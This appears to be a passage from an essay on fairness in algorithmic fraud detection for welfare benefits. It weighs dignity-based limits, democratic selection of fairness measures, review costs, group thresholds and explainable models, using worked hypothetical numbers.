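A limit meant to protect dignity can block a better result. In the earlier example, hearings before human officials cleared 105 of the 140 innocent people the first tool flagged, and the other 35 lost their payments. Suppose a program that decided cases after considering claimants' written accounts would wrongly penalize only 20. If the limit requires a human decision, the office has to accept 15 more wrongful penalties, and it would have to do so even if the difference were 150. The families affected could object that losing their income for something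 they didn't do violates their dignity too. Ranking dignity first doesn't help when dignity is a reason for both options. The distinction between doing harm and failing to prevent it doesn't help either, because the office itself would stop the payments in both cases.

Much therefore depends on what the limit includes. If it banned all judgements based on group statistics, it would exclude every tool the office could buy. A duty to give reasons and a hearing is safer, because people who disagree about machines can still agree on it. Even then, someone must decide how much each criterion counts before the second stage can settle the choice between the second and third tools.

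### Leaving the balance to the public

Pluralists accept that several values matter and doubt that any formula ranks them correctly. Wong's *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* gives the fullest defense of letting the public decide. Wong argues that every fairness measure serves some people's interests better than others'. For example, officials want an algorithm's flags to be reliable, while innocent people want a low risk of being flagged. Choosing a measure is therefore political, and in a democracy the people it significantly affects should have a say, directly or indirectly. Because reasonable people will continue to disagree, a legitimate process for choosing matters more than a correct definition of fairness.

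For that process, Wong adapts Daniels and Sabin's conditions for health services, such as publishing reasons and allowing challenges. Wong adds that an institution must explain in plain language what each option would do to whom, and that using a tool is illegitimate if its makers can't explain this. This addition partly answers Heinrichs, who found that a procedure of this kind can leave unequal effects in place. Wong also adopts the philosopher Gabriele Badano's proposal that decision-makers should look for the option "most acceptable to people to whom the choice is least acceptable". They may not override the claims of the most vulnerable by appealing to the efficiency of society as a whole.

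Badano's test is attractive, but its result depends on how one measures a complaint. An innocent person in the first group has an expected loss of 0.20 units under the second tool and 0.22 under the third. For an innocent person in the second group, the figures are 0.10 and about 0.01. If the strongest complaint belongs to whoever bears the heaviest burden, the test selects the second tool, because 0.20 is less than 0.22. If it belongs to whoever would gain most from the alternative, the test selects the third tool, because switching to it would spare an innocent member of the second group about 0.09, while switching away from it would spare an innocent member of the first group only 0.02. Measuring complaints by potential gain seems better, since it allows a small loss to prevent a larger one, but people who give strong priority to the worst-off would reject it.

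The result also depends on whom the office invites. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) asked 329 people which details a bail algorithm could fairly use, and found that their answers were significantly related to their political views. An office could therefore steer the result by choosing who sits on the panel. It could also ignore the panel, as Amsterdam did when its Participation Council wanted Smart Check stopped.

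Courts are a poor substitute for such a process. *Polycentrism, not polemics?* (2025) applies the legal theorist Lon Fuller's point that a two-party dispute is a bad setting for dividing something among many, because a gain for one changes what is left for the others. If a claimant in the first group persuaded a court to replace the first tool with the second, innocent people in the second group would face twice the risk without having been heard in the case.

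Some citizens may object to the balance itself. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues that calling an algorithm biased makes moral demands on other people, who are entitled to a public justification, and that nobody should simply impose an egalitarian account of bias on them. This is a reasonable point, but an office that ignores group differences also imposes a view of fairness and owes people the same justification.

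Wong assumes that the competing preferences are all morally defensible. That assumption excludes a majority's wish to humiliate people on benefits, but someone has to decide which preferences are defensible, and they can't do it by vote. Pluralists therefore need a limit much like Ahn's.

### Individual review, consistency and speed

Wong notes that a health service can't meet every claim because its resources are finite, whereas measures of fairness conflict mathematically. Money can relieve the first conflict directly, but it can relieve the second only by paying for better predictions or making mistakes less harmful. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) draws a similar lesson from the impossibility theorems and argues that the field should change its method from formal to substantive fairness.

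The conflict between individual review and speed is about money. Suppose the first tool's 700 flags arrive at once, each review takes two hours, and two officials each work 35 hours a week. They need 20 weeks, and the average claimant waits about ten. If the office keeps paying all claimants until their reviews and overpays the 560 overclaimers by $50 a week each, the delay costs $280,000, some of which the office can recover. Four officials would work the same total hours but finish in half the time, which would halve that cost.

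Review also threatens equal treatment, because officials differ. If the office assigned files at random, and one official cleared 105 of 350 while the other cleared 70, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. Training, shared standards and a second reader for close cases would narrow the gap. Review conflicts logically with equal treatment only where officials are free to choose between several reasonable answers, since they can then treat like cases differently. The office can limit this conflict by publishing decisions and following them as precedents, so that officials use their discretion once for each kind of case.

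### Different thresholds for different groups

Group thresholds can serve two purposes, and only one of them necessarily conflicts with individual treatment. If the office wants equal error rates when risk is distributed differently in the two groups, it must sometimes treat claimants with the same estimated risk differently. Changing the budget would not remove this conflict if the estimates stayed the same. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) predicts that people will object when less qualified individuals benefit from a group measure, and says that organizations need sound justifications for the measures they choose.

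The other purpose is to account for unequal harm. Suppose missing an overclaim does 2 units of harm. The rule c/(c + m) then gives a threshold of 50% for someone who loses 2 units from a wrongful investigation and 33% for someone who loses 1. An office that knows only people's groups might apply 50% to the first group and 33% to the second. This is unfair to a member of the second group who also has no savings and so would lose 2 units. The conflict here comes from missing data, and adding a question about savings to the form might remove most of it. The office could then set each claimant's threshold by her own situation and ignore her group.

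### Explainable models and wrongful flags

Anyone free to use complex models can also use simple ones, so the best model of any kind is at least as accurate as the best simple one. But the best simple model isn't necessarily less accurate. The two-input formula that matched COMPAS shows that the gap can be negligible, and where a gap exists, better data or more skilled programmers may close it.

Suppose a gap remains. The third tool, which is opaque, flags 65 innocent people, and a simple tool that finds as many overclaimers flags 100. Reviewers who can see why the simple tool flagged someone clear 80 of the 100. Without such explanations, they clear only 39 of the 65. The simple tool then leads to 35 more needless investigations but to 20 wrongful penalties instead of 26. It does less harm overall if a wrongful penalty is at least six times as bad as a needless investigation.

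The office could also limit the opaque tool to choosing which files to open, and base every penalty on evidence such as a bank statement. It could then give claimants a real reason for a penalty, but not for opening their files. By Giovanola and Tiribelli's standard, that may be enough to rule the tool out.

Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that people remain dependent on experts or officials even when they are told how a system works or what would have changed their result, and that explanations should help the public scrutinize power. For the office, that could mean publishing its error rates and its reasons for choosing the tool. This takes some money and skill, but it doesn't require a simpler model or add any wrongful flags.
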